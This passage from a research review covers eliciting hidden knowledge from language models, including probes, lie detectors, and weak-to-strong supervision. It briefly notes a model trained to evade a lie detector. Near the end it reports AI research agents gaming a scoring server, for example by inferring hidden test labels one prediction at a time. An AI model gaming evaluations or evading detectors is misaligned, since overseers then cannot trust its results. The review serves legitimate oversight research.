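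Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more consistency requirements wouldn't solve the problem. Representing what various groups and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and those beliefs are often consistent too. This is an even bigger problem for a model that imitates one weak demonstrator, because the demonstrator's beliefs are then the most useful thing to represent. The researchers admit, however, that their probes may not have found anything as sophisticated as Alice's beliefs. In the movie experiment, a probe could have succeeded by detecting whether Alice's word matched the last word of the text.

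### Models trained to make mistakes for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve datasets, 96 models in all, to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when Bob appeared. The researchers therefore knew both the correct answer and the mistaken one. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 14 + 25 = 49.

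The researchers trained probes on the right answers in Alice's prompts, then applied them to Bob's prompts without further training. The model's answer in Alice's prompts is also the right answer, so a probe could learn to read either one. Because the two can differ in Bob's prompts, the probe's results there show which one it learned.

The researchers measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers averaged 0.53 at detecting the truth, and one trained and tested on Alice's prompts averaged 0.89. The best type of probe closed 89% of that gap when trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's, reaching about 0.85. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it closed 75% of the gap.

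Only some of Bob's mistakes depend on the right answer. A model needs the correct sum to predict which wrong sum he accepts, but it only has to look for positive words to predict whether he thinks a review is positive. If models kept the truth only when it helped them predict mistakes, we might expect probes to do better on arithmetic than on reviews.

| Task | How Bob answers | Share of the gap closed |
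|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Looks for words like "not" and "never" | 98% |
| Is a review positive? | Looks for positive words | 92% |
| Is a city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Checks whether it is in the Eastern Hemisphere | 91% |
| Addition | Accepts a first digit that is one too high | 92% |
| Multiplication | Accepts a first digit that is one too high | 90% |
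| Squaring | Accepts a first digit that is one too high | 80% |

They didn't do better. The models kept information about the correct answer even when they didn't need it to predict Bob's answer. But they had strong-first training with Alice's correct answers mixed in, so the training rewarded them for keeping that information, as it did with the password-locked models. The result doesn't show that a model trained only on Bob's answers would have learned it.

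Word order may also explain part of the result. In the arithmetic prompts, the name comes after the problem. These models process text from left to right, so their computations on the problem's text can't depend on the name, much as the rating can't affect Maia-2's board encoder. In the three tasks at the top of the table, however, the name comes first, and the probes did at least as well.

In middle layers, the probes' outputs usually still matched the truth in Bob's prompts, but in later layers they sometimes matched Bob's answers instead. A new probe trained on the right answers in Bob's prompts still reached 0.862 in the final layer, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. The final layer therefore seems to contain both the truth and the answer the model is about to give, and a probe trained on prompts where the two agree may pick up the wrong one. Mallen and colleagues recommend using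 the earliest layer where a probe works nearly as well as in the best layer.

Contrast-consistent search closed 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the data, which is its intended use. One advantage was that it rarely switched to Bob's answers when it worked well on Alice's questions.

### Answers a model recognizes but doesn't give

Nobody trained a model to make mistakes in Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues' *Inside-Out* (2025), which looks for hidden knowledge of ordinary facts. It defines how well a model knows the answer to a question as the share of pairs, each made up of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right one gets the higher score:

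*K* = (number of pairs with *S*(right) > *S*(wrong)) / (number of pairs).

The score *S* can be external, using only the probabilities the model assigns to words, or internal, such as a probe's output. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher *K* than every external one.

One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The researchers paired each of two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones, making eight pairs. When they scored answers by the probability that Gemma 2 would write them, the right answer scored higher in three pairs. When they asked the model whether each answer was true and used the probability of "True" as the score, it scored higher in five, and with the probe it scored higher in all eight.

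Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each. The probe gave a higher *K* than any external score for every model and type of question. The advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 7.2% of the questions, the model never gave a right answer in 1,000 attempts and assigned the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one.

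These models recognized more correct answers than they could easily produce, but recognizing a supplied answer is easier than producing one. Using the probe to pick from the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the right answer to the list whenever the model hadn't produced it. That higher figure isn't evidence of recoverable behavior in the sense used here, because it includes questions for which the researchers supplied the answer.

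### How much was hidden in the first place

Some knowledge that seems detectable only with a probe is already visible in the model's output scores. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested a small Qwen model on whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the other half differed from a valid conclusion by a single edit. The model output "yes" every time, but a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even for types of argument it hadn't been trained on.

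The researchers then looked at the margin between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". The margin also tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89, but it was always above zero, so the model always answered "yes". For example, if valid conclusions had a margin of 5 and invalid ones a margin of 3, the model would answer "yes" to both, but a threshold of 4 would separate them perfectly. Changing the threshold raised the real model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect, mainly because the examples shifted the margins. In a larger model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the margin was less than 0.01.

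A single number can't give a model logical ability, so the better answers were recoverable, and they weren't concealed from anyone who could see the scores. Villuri and colleagues distinguish this from two other cases. If a probe can read the answer but the margin can't separate right from wrong, the knowledge is concealed. If neither works, the model may not have the knowledge. When they asked the model where an ant would end up after a long series of moves on a grid, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so the model probably hadn't computed the answer. For short series, the scores were 0.59 and 0.70, which suggests some concealed knowledge. If a model trained to imitate a mistaken novice knows the better move, that knowledge would also have to be concealed, because the model's scores correctly favor the novice's mistake.

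Villuri and colleagues also found that probes can look better than they are when a model writes its own answers. Ten simple features of the answer text predicted correctness at least as well as probes of the activations did. Ranking several answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues did, avoids part of this problem because it holds the question's difficulty constant.

### Probes on models that play a part

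Bob makes only one kind of mistake per dataset, but a model playing a conspiracy theorist has to make many mistakes that fit together. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 answers they collected from three language models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts. Many probes failed, and the failures were worst when the right and wrong answers came from the same character. This suggests that some probes succeed by detecting that the model is playing an unreliable character, which doesn't help distinguish that character's true statements from its false ones.

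Some evidence suggests that models represent truth separately from what a character would believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that a probe for what people of a given era believed was nearly perpendicular to its probe for truth. According to the paper, however, truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than anything like belief.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which the models revealed in their written reasoning. Methods that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning got 82% right, averaged over true and false statements, but this was partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support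 confident claims about what models believe.

A model may also know something that a probe fails to find. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes a model trained to evade the paper's detector.

### Tests for a probe

A powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a probe that identifies parts of speech, one can give every distinct word a random part of speech and train the same kind of probe on those labels. It can succeed only by memorizing which word has which label. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts it in a formula,

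selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If a probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the random one, its selectivity is only 5 percentage points, and the 97% is weak evidence about the model. Selectivity is an imperfect measure, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored 74% on random parts of speech, and questioned whether such scores come from the probe alone, since the model's activations may make the random task easier.

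More specific controls can rule out particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether activations copied from a model's written reasoning would help it answer correctly. Earlier activations help more often, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting how early an activation came. The study therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same point in the reasoning, and all 50 of its main probes beat this control. Shuffling labels among boards with a piece on the same square would show whether Jiao and colleagues' threat probes detect more than the piece.

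Control tasks don't show whether a probe detects truth or something that usually accompanies it. To test this, researchers can apply the probe, without refitting it, in a setting where the two differ, as Mallen and colleagues did when they moved from Alice to Bob. Probes vary widely in how well they transfer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier work in which probes trained on one task often failed on others, though training on more than 40 datasets helped. Probes trained on positive statements can also fail on negated ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that such failures may have more to do with the language model than with the probe.

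Neither kind of test shows that the model uses the information, so researchers also have to change it. Mallen and colleagues reflected the activations *h* across the middle of a probe's direction *w*, which has length 1:

*h′* = *h* − 2⟨*h* − μ, *w*⟩*w*,

where μ is the average activation. Activations that were 3 units towards "true" end up 3 units towards "false", and everything at right angles to the probe's direction stays the same. They compared two ways of finding the direction, logistic regression and simply subtracting the average activations for false statements from those for true ones. The two read the truth in Bob's prompts about equally well, closing 81% and 76% of the gap. But reflecting along the simple difference changed the models' answers much more. A direction can therefore be good for reading the truth without being the one that the model relies on.

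### Four standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein propose four standards for saying that something inside a language model represents its beliefs. The representation should be accurate on matters we would expect the model to get right. It should be coherent, so that it doesn't mark both a statement and its negation as true. It should be uniform, working the same way across subjects. And the model should use it to produce its output. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone, and that a representation can meet some of the standards to a degree.

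Imitation models are difficult to judge by these standards. Suppose a model trained to imitate one confused novice represents what the novice thinks of each move. This representation could be coherent and uniform, and the model would use it for every prediction. It would fail only the accuracy standard, and only in positions where the novice is confused. A representation of the best move would be accurate, but the model might not use it. By these standards, the model might be better described as believing the novice's opinion than the truth.

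Quirky models can be studied in more than one setting. If a model uses the truth to answer for Alice and still encodes it when answering for Bob, there is a fairly good case that it knows the truth in both settings. Weak-only training has no Alice, so the model may never use the better move openly. Researchers would have to show that information about the better move affects the model's forecast in some other way, for example by helping it predict how often novices go wrong.

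### Does a chessboard know the best move?

A good test of knowledge should not count a chessboard as knowing the best move, even though the rules and the positions of the pieces determine it.

A program can describe the board with 768 yes-or-no inputs, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. A linear probe adds up a weight for every piece that is present and compares the total with a threshold. It can't even tell whether White's queen attacks Black's knight. Consider four boards that are the same except for these two pieces, with nothing standing between them:

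| | Knight on e5 | Knight on e4 |
|---|---|---|
| Queen on h5 | Attacked | Not attacked |
| Queen on h4 | Not attacked | Attacked |

Across the two attacked boards, each piece occupies each of its two squares once. The same is true across the other two boards. The two pairs therefore have the same total score whatever the weights are, so the attacked boards can't both score above the threshold while the other two both score below it.

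A network can make this information readable by combining the inputs. Villuri and colleagues saw this with text. The premises already determined whether each conclusion was valid, but the researchers' probes scored only 0.50 to 0.60 up to layer 4, then 0.95 or more by layer 16. The network had worked out the answer from its input without adding any information about it.

A stronger probe can hide this difference. If the probe contains a chess engine, it can find the best move from the raw board. If it does as well on the raw board as on a network's activations, the chess knowledge is in the probe. A control task wouldn't reveal this, because the engine can't predict random labels and so the probe would look highly selective.

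The raw board would also pass a transfer test, since it is the same at every rating setting and any probe that works on it at the expert setting works at the novice setting. It would also pass a crude test of whether the model uses the information, because moving the queen away from h5 changes the model's forecast. But moving the queen also changes the best move, so the new forecast doesn't show that the model had worked out the best move. To show that, researchers would have to alter the network's estimate of the best move while leaving the board unchanged, and the raw board contains no such estimate.

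For a network trained only on novice games, the probe should therefore be too simple to play chess itself. It should be able to read the knight move from the network's activations, but not from the board or from an untrained network's activations. If pushing the activations along the probe's direction also changed the network's prediction from the pawn push to the knight move, the network would have more than the information that any chessboard contains.

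## Strong models trained on weaker models' labels

Researchers can also look for hidden knowledge without examining a model's internals. They can train a capable model on a weaker model's answers, mistakes included, and check whether it becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using small models as stand-ins for the people. The small model is the weak demonstrator, and the large one gets strong-first training.

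### Three models and a score

The experiment compares three models. The *weak supervisor* is a small pretrained model that the researchers fine-tune on correct labels. It then labels new examples and gets some of them wrong. The *strong student* is a larger pretrained model that they fine-tune on those labels. The *strong ceiling* is the same larger model fine-tuned on correct labels instead. The score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

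PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling. In a side experiment on sorting photographs, the supervisor was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, so the PGR was 7.6 / 18.3, or about 0.42.

A smaller student in the same experiment reached only 60.7%, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR was about 0.58. It recovered a larger share of a smaller gap, so a higher PGR doesn't always mean a better student.

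### Language tasks, chess and people's preferences

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. Burns and colleagues turned 22 language datasets, on subjects such as science, ethics and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with the weakest supervisors, and larger students tended to recover more.

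In the chess experiments, students trained on a supervisor's answers to 50,000 puzzles, where the task was to find the best first move. The PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, the opposite of the language result. Training in steps, with each model labeling puzzles for a slightly larger one, improved the results.

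The chess games in the pretraining data were all between players rated at least 1800, so these students had already learned from fairly strong players. Some students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than a model of the same size with no puzzle training. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor and still be worse at puzzles than it was before puzzle training.

The third task was reward modeling, or predicting which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. That share rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the answers. This step didn't show the student which answers people preferred, so it may have helped by making distinctions between good and bad answers easier to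 use.

### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues also tried a *confidence loss*, which trains the student partly on its own opinion. If *w* is the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes, the student's training target becomes

(1 − α)*w* + α*ŝ*,

where *ŝ* is 1 if the student leans towards yes and 0 otherwise. The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

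Suppose the supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.3, but the student leans towards yes. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training pushes the student towards yes. With ordinary training, the target would be 0.3.

For the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also used the fact that half the right answers were yes, setting the student's threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as yes. That adjustment made little difference on most datasets, but it would be hard to apply to tasks with many possible answers.

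Reinforcing a student's own answers improves its accuracy only if the student is right more often than its supervisor when they disagree. The large gain therefore suggests that GPT-4 had better answers than its supervisor's available early in training. It had already seen some weak labels by then, so those answers could have come from pretraining and the labels together.

### How much the students copied

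Ordinary training rewards a student for imitating its supervisor perfectly, but a student that did so would have a PGR of zero. The gain in these experiments depended on training that stopped well short of perfect imitation.

The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, because they agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. For example, if a supervisor were right 70% of the time and its student agreed with it 80% of the time, they would share a mistake on at least 10% of the questions. But larger students copied fewer mistakes, even though they had more capacity to learn them. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models from limited data.

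With longer training, the student copied more of the supervisor's errors. In reward modeling, when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks. But finding that peak requires correct labels, so nobody could use this method with only weak labels.

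Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a limit that helps explain this. If *D* is the average excess log loss between the supervisor's predictions and the student's, then

|student's error − supervisor's error| ≤ *C*√*D*

for some constant *C*. Training makes *D* smaller, and so it also shrinks the largest possible improvement. The bound assumes that no model gives any answer a probability of zero. It applies in both directions, so a student that stays close to a good supervisor can't become much worse either.

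How much the student improves on its labels depends on the kind of errors in them as well as the number. In another test, Burns and colleagues kept the labels' accuracy fixed and changed which ones were wrong. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but it gained very little when they built the supervisor from a subset of the student's own features, which made the supervisor's answers easy for the student to reproduce.

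They then made copying trivial by adding a sentence with the supervisor's opinion to every question. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original questions to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. These students started with the same pretrained knowledge as before, but they learned to copy the supervisor's answer from the question.

### Two ways the results may be too optimistic

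Burns and colleagues give two main reasons why supervising a superhuman model could be harder than their experiments suggest.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* calls one difference between its experiments and the future problem *imitation saliency*. GPT-4 hadn't learned during pretraining to predict a small model's mistakes. A future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so it could easily copy a person's mistaken label. Christiano and colleagues worried about this kind of model, which they called a human simulator. The test that includes the supervisor's opinion in the question is an extreme case of a label that is easy to copy.

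The other is *pretraining leakage*. The pretraining text probably included many of the test questions, or similar ones, along with good answers from people. That may have made the students' knowledge unusually easy to bring out. A superhuman model might instead develop its best abilities through reinforcement learning or some other process, without ever seeing anyone demonstrate them.

The photograph experiment partly addresses leakage. Its students were linear classifiers on top of vision models trained on images without category labels, and they still recovered roughly half the gap. But those vision models could have learned which photographs look alike, so the supervisor may only have had to name groups that the student could already tell apart.

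Both caveats also apply when a language model imitates weak human demonstrators, because its pretraining data includes many students' mistakes as well as correct solutions.

### Weak labels as pointers

One explanation for the gain is that the student already has most of what it needs, and the labels only show it which of its abilities to use. A supervisor that is right 70% of the time could be good enough for that, even if it couldn't teach the ability to a model that lacked it.

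Burns and colleagues found some support for this by training linear probes on their models' final activations. With correct labels, a probe on the original student was 72% accurate on average, while fine-tuning the whole student reached 82%. When they fine-tuned the student on weak labels first and then trained a new probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%, so training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations.

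Two papers from May 2026 formalize this explanation as theorems. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) study a student network with one hidden layer and *d*-dimensional inputs. The quality of an answer is a sum of parts, one for each task, and each part depends on a single feature, which is a direction in the input space. Pretraining has given the student a smaller space of *s* dimensions that contains the target task's direction, but not the direction itself.

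The student can provably find the direction from roughly *s*^1.5 weakly labeled examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. If *d* is 10,000 and *s* is 100, that is about 1,000 examples. Without the head start, any method would need on the order of 10,000.

This requires several assumptions:

- The supervisor has already learned the target direction almost exactly.
- Nearly all the student's training examples lie in the smaller space.
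- The reward for the target task is an even polynomial, which gives the same value for an input and its opposite.
- The other tasks have enough neurons of their own, if the student is to keep its other skills.

The last point is an advantage over the ordinary fine-tuning the paper analyzes, which can damage skills related to the target one. But the theorem's accuracy guarantee is limited by the supervisor's own error, so it doesn't ensure that the student ends up closer to the target direction than its supervisor. The theorem explains how a weak model can efficiently point to a feature, but not why the student should then do better than the weak model on the same task.

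Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study what happens without the head start. In their model, too, the right answer depends on one direction in the input, and the function relating them is complicated enough that small steps from a random starting point don't reveal that direction. A student that starts with random weights learns essentially nothing from the available data, even with correct labels. They model pretraining as finding the direction in which the inputs vary most. If that direction stands out from the noise and is close enough to the one that determines the answer, the student starts where training moves it towards the right answer. This requires the supervisor's bias and the learning rate to be small, and the bias eventually stops the improvement.

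The proof guarantees this region only within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the target, depending on the function, but in simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees.

They also tested real language models, using 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B saved during pretraining. They trained each version to judge which of two answers was more helpful or more harmless, using labels from models with about a billion parameters. The earliest versions, including about the first 15 of Pythia, did not outperform the models that supplied the labels. Later versions did, and then performance leveled off.

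For Pythia on the harmlessness task, the accuracy of a linear probe explained about 90% of the variation in the students' performance. We would expect a strong relationship, because the students were also linear classifiers on frozen activations and differed from the probe mainly in learning from weak labels instead of correct ones. A version of Pythia with more readable features should therefore produce both a more accurate probe and a better student.

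### Improving without knowing the answer

A student can also remove some of its supervisor's errors without already knowing the right answer. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives the simplest case, for tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference from the truth.

Suppose a supervisor estimates a quantity from two wordings of the same question, and answers 4 to one and 1 to the other. The right answer to both is 2. The student knows only that the two questions mean the same thing, so it has to give the same answer twice. The closest it can get to the supervisor's answers is 2.5 each time. The average squared errors are

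supervisor: (2² + 1²) / 2 = 2.5

student: (0.5² + 0.5²) / 2 = 0.25.

The *misfit*, the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's, is 2.25, which is exactly how much the student improved. If we plot each pair of answers as a point, the student's point is the closest one to the supervisor's on the line where both answers are equal. The segment joining the two points meets that line at a right angle, so the result follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

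More generally, the supervisor's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit. This requires that the student can represent the right answers and that it finds the closest fit to the supervisor's answers. The set of functions the student can represent must also be convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its members. If the supervisor had answered 4 to both wordings, the misfit would be zero and the student would copy the mistake.

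Neural networks usually don't form a convex set. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to the log loss used in classification. It relaxes convexity by letting the student be a weighted average of several models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), it is enough for the student to approach a certain average over possible supervisors, without assuming convexity or that the student can represent the truth. The paper also finds that more confident students gain more, which fits the success of the confidence loss.

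*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) applies a similar idea to classification. For example, three movie reviews might paraphrase one another, with two labeled correctly and one incorrectly. A student that gives all three the same answer matches two labels if it is right and only one if it is wrong, so fitting the labels as closely as possible corrects the mistake. This is much like averaging over many demonstrators, except that the average is over one demonstrator's answers to similar questions.

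They call this *pseudolabel correction*. In the other effect they describe, *coverage expansion*, the student can answer questions the supervisor left unlabeled, because those questions resemble labeled ones.

Their theorem for correction considers one class at a time, such as all the truly negative reviews. Suppose the supervisor mislabels a share *a* of them, less than half. If the student always gives similar reviews the same answer, then

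student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + *a*(1 − 1.5*c*).

The number *c* measures *expansion*, or how thoroughly the correctly labeled examples are connected to the mislabeled ones. The theorem requires that large enough groups of correctly labeled examples have similar examples among the mislabeled ones, and that the student fit the labels fairly well. If the student is only mostly consistent, the bound is weaker or the theorem requires a stronger kind of expansion. For unlabeled questions, the theorem instead requires enough similar questions with right labels and enough with wrong ones.

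The researchers tested this on movie reviews with a crude supervisor. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. A student that only counted words could match these labels perfectly using the same two words, so it would learn nothing else. Their student was therefore a linear classifier on top of a pretrained model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers.

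| Reviews | Expansion | Supervisor's error | Student's error where the supervisor gave a label | Student's error where it gave none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The errors reported for the student are the worst across five training runs. The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews, where expansion was high, but none overall on positive reviews, where expansion was lower. It also did much better than chance on reviews with neither word.

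This student had learned in pretraining which reviews were alike. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that such pretraining isn't always necessary. Their supervisor and student are both linear models with the same inputs and the same training rule, and the student has no pretraining. If several sets of weights fit the student's examples perfectly, the rule selects the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

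A small example shows how the student can still win. Each input has two numbers. The first is 3 or −3, the second is 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally likely. The right answer is just the first number. The supervisor adds twice the second number by mistake, so its average squared error is 4. The student sees one example with the supervisor's answer:

- If the input is (3, 1), the supervisor answers 5. The smallest weights that give 5 are 1.5 and 0.5. The student's average squared error on new inputs is 9 × 0.5² + 0.5² = 2.5.
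- If the input is (3, −1), the supervisor answers 1. The smallest weights are 0.3 and −0.1, and the error is 9 × 0.7² + 0.1² = 4.42.

The two remaining inputs have the signs reversed and lead to the same weights. The student's error therefore averages 3.46, lower than the supervisor's 4. If the student had a second example that wasn't the first with its signs reversed, it would learn the supervisor's exact weights, including the mistake, and its error would rise to 4.

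The student improves because it has too little data to copy the supervisor fully, and it loses more of the supervisor's error than of the useful signal. Zeinalpour and Najafi find the same effect with many input variables. Their theorem assumes normally distributed inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others, and noise in the supervisor's original labels. The strength of the *i*th direction falls as *i*^−α. If α is between 1 and 2, the student outperforms the supervisor whenever its number of examples is a fixed fraction, below 1, of the number of input variables. If α is between 2 and about 2.41, the fraction must also exceed a threshold. With as many examples as input variables, the student always copies the supervisor exactly.

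A gain over the supervisor is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the student knew anything beforehand.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

The two explanations predict different results when researchers change what the student knows or what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes.

| Experiment | If weak labels point to what the student knows | If the student filters out errors | Result so far |
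|---|---|---|---|
| Use students with little or no pretraining | No gain | Some gain is possible | Early Pythia versions don't gain, but the linear students in the theory do |
| Make the mistakes easier to predict without changing their number | The gain may survive | The gain shrinks | The gain shrinks, and nearly vanishes when the question includes the supervisor's answer |
| Train on weak labels, then probe for the right answer | The answer gets easier to read | No clear prediction | Accuracy rises from 72% to 78% |

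None of these results is decisive. Pretraining teaches a model both which questions are alike and what their answers are, so the Pythia result fits both explanations. The effect of predictable mistakes is easier to explain as error filtering, but a student that knows the right answer could also learn to copy the mistakes, because training on the labels rewards copying. The probe result is the best evidence of the three for pointing, but Burns and colleagues needed correct labels to train the probe.

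A better experiment would use a group of similar questions that the student answers correctly when prompted before fine-tuning, but that the supervisor gets wrong in the same way. Error filtering couldn't help, because no question in the group would have the right label. If the student still answered the questions correctly after training, it would have to be relying on something it knew before. Researchers could also run the reverse experiment, with noisy labels about made-up people and places, where any gain would have to come from filtering.

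Both explanations could be true at once. In the photograph experiment, for instance, the student may have filtered out the supervisor's errors using its existing knowledge of which images look alike, rather than knowledge of the answers.

### Automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better training methods. Each copy had its own workspace, and all of them could use a shared forum and a server that returned the PGR of any set of predictions. The supervisor and student were Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, respectively. Their task was again to predict which chatbot answer people would prefer.

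Two of the human researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000. Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, which use different information:

| Method | Main information used | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search and evolution | A direction in the student's hidden states, and whether its answer survives swapping the two options | 0.93 |
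| Corrected labels | The student's scores for each option before training | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Whether examples that the student represents similarly have the same weak label | 0.75 |
| Confident examples first | The supervisor's confidence | 0.68 |
| Learnability | How far the student's loss on each example falls during training | 0.62 |

The highest-scoring method uses a contrast-consistent probe to find a direction that might represent which answer is better. It then gives more weight to training examples on which the probe and the supervisor agree. A further stage, which uses no labels, makes small random changes to the student and repeatedly moves it towards those that make its answers confident and consistent.

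The method that corrects labels estimates when the supervisor is reliable and combines its label with the student's original opinion. Suppose the student gives answer A a probability of 80%, but the supervisor chooses B, and supervisors are right 70% of the time on questions like this. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63,

so the student trains mostly towards A. If the supervisor were right 90% of the time, the probability of A would be only 0.31.

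These two methods start from information that was in the student before it was trained on weak labels, which supports the idea that it had useful knowledge. Overlap density is closer to the theory of Lang and colleagues, since it searches for labels that fit their neighbors. Starting with the supervisor's most confident examples uses no information from inside the student, yet this method scored 0.68, nearly three times the human result. A good part of the gap may therefore close without special access to what the student knows.

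### Transfer to other tasks and a larger model

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were partly choosing methods that happened to suit the test questions. Results on new tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested two leading methods on checking math answers and computer code, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, where the human result was about half as high. The other scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code.

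Wen and colleagues say the method that failed on code did so because it depends heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much weaker for code than for math. This fits the idea that the method draws on knowledge the student already has, since it failed where the student had less.

They also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with Anthropic's own training system and preference data. It improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they asked for those preferences badly, since they had the model choose A or B in a single token and it might have done better if it could reason first. If they are right, Sonnet 4 had the knowledge and the method failed to reach it, but the experiment can't rule out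 that it lacked the knowledge.

### What a high PGR can hide

The agents also found ways to score well without improving the student's judgment, by getting correct answers from sources other than the student or its supervisor. On math, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and had the student always choose it. On code, agents ran the programs against tests to see which worked. Some worked out the hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

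Even an accurate PGR doesn't measure the share of a student's hidden knowledge that training has brought out, because the ceiling model may have learned something from the correct labels it was trained on. The ceiling may therefore be higher than "everything the strong model knows", which is how Burns and colleagues intuitively describe it. In the chess experiment, the ceiling model saw the right move in tens of thousands of puzzles. Some of the gap could be skill it learned from those puzzles. If so, a student that fell short of the ceiling might have had no hidden knowledge left to recover.

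The opposite problem arises when the ceiling is too low. If the supervisor is 70% accurate and the ceiling is 72%, a student that scores 71% has a PGR of 0.5, even if it knows far more than fine-tuning on correct labels brought out. A student could also match the ceiling's overall accuracy while getting different questions right.

To judge hidden competence, it would help to separately report the student's accuracy, before and after training, on questions the supervisor consistently gets wrong, since averaging can't correct those mistakes.

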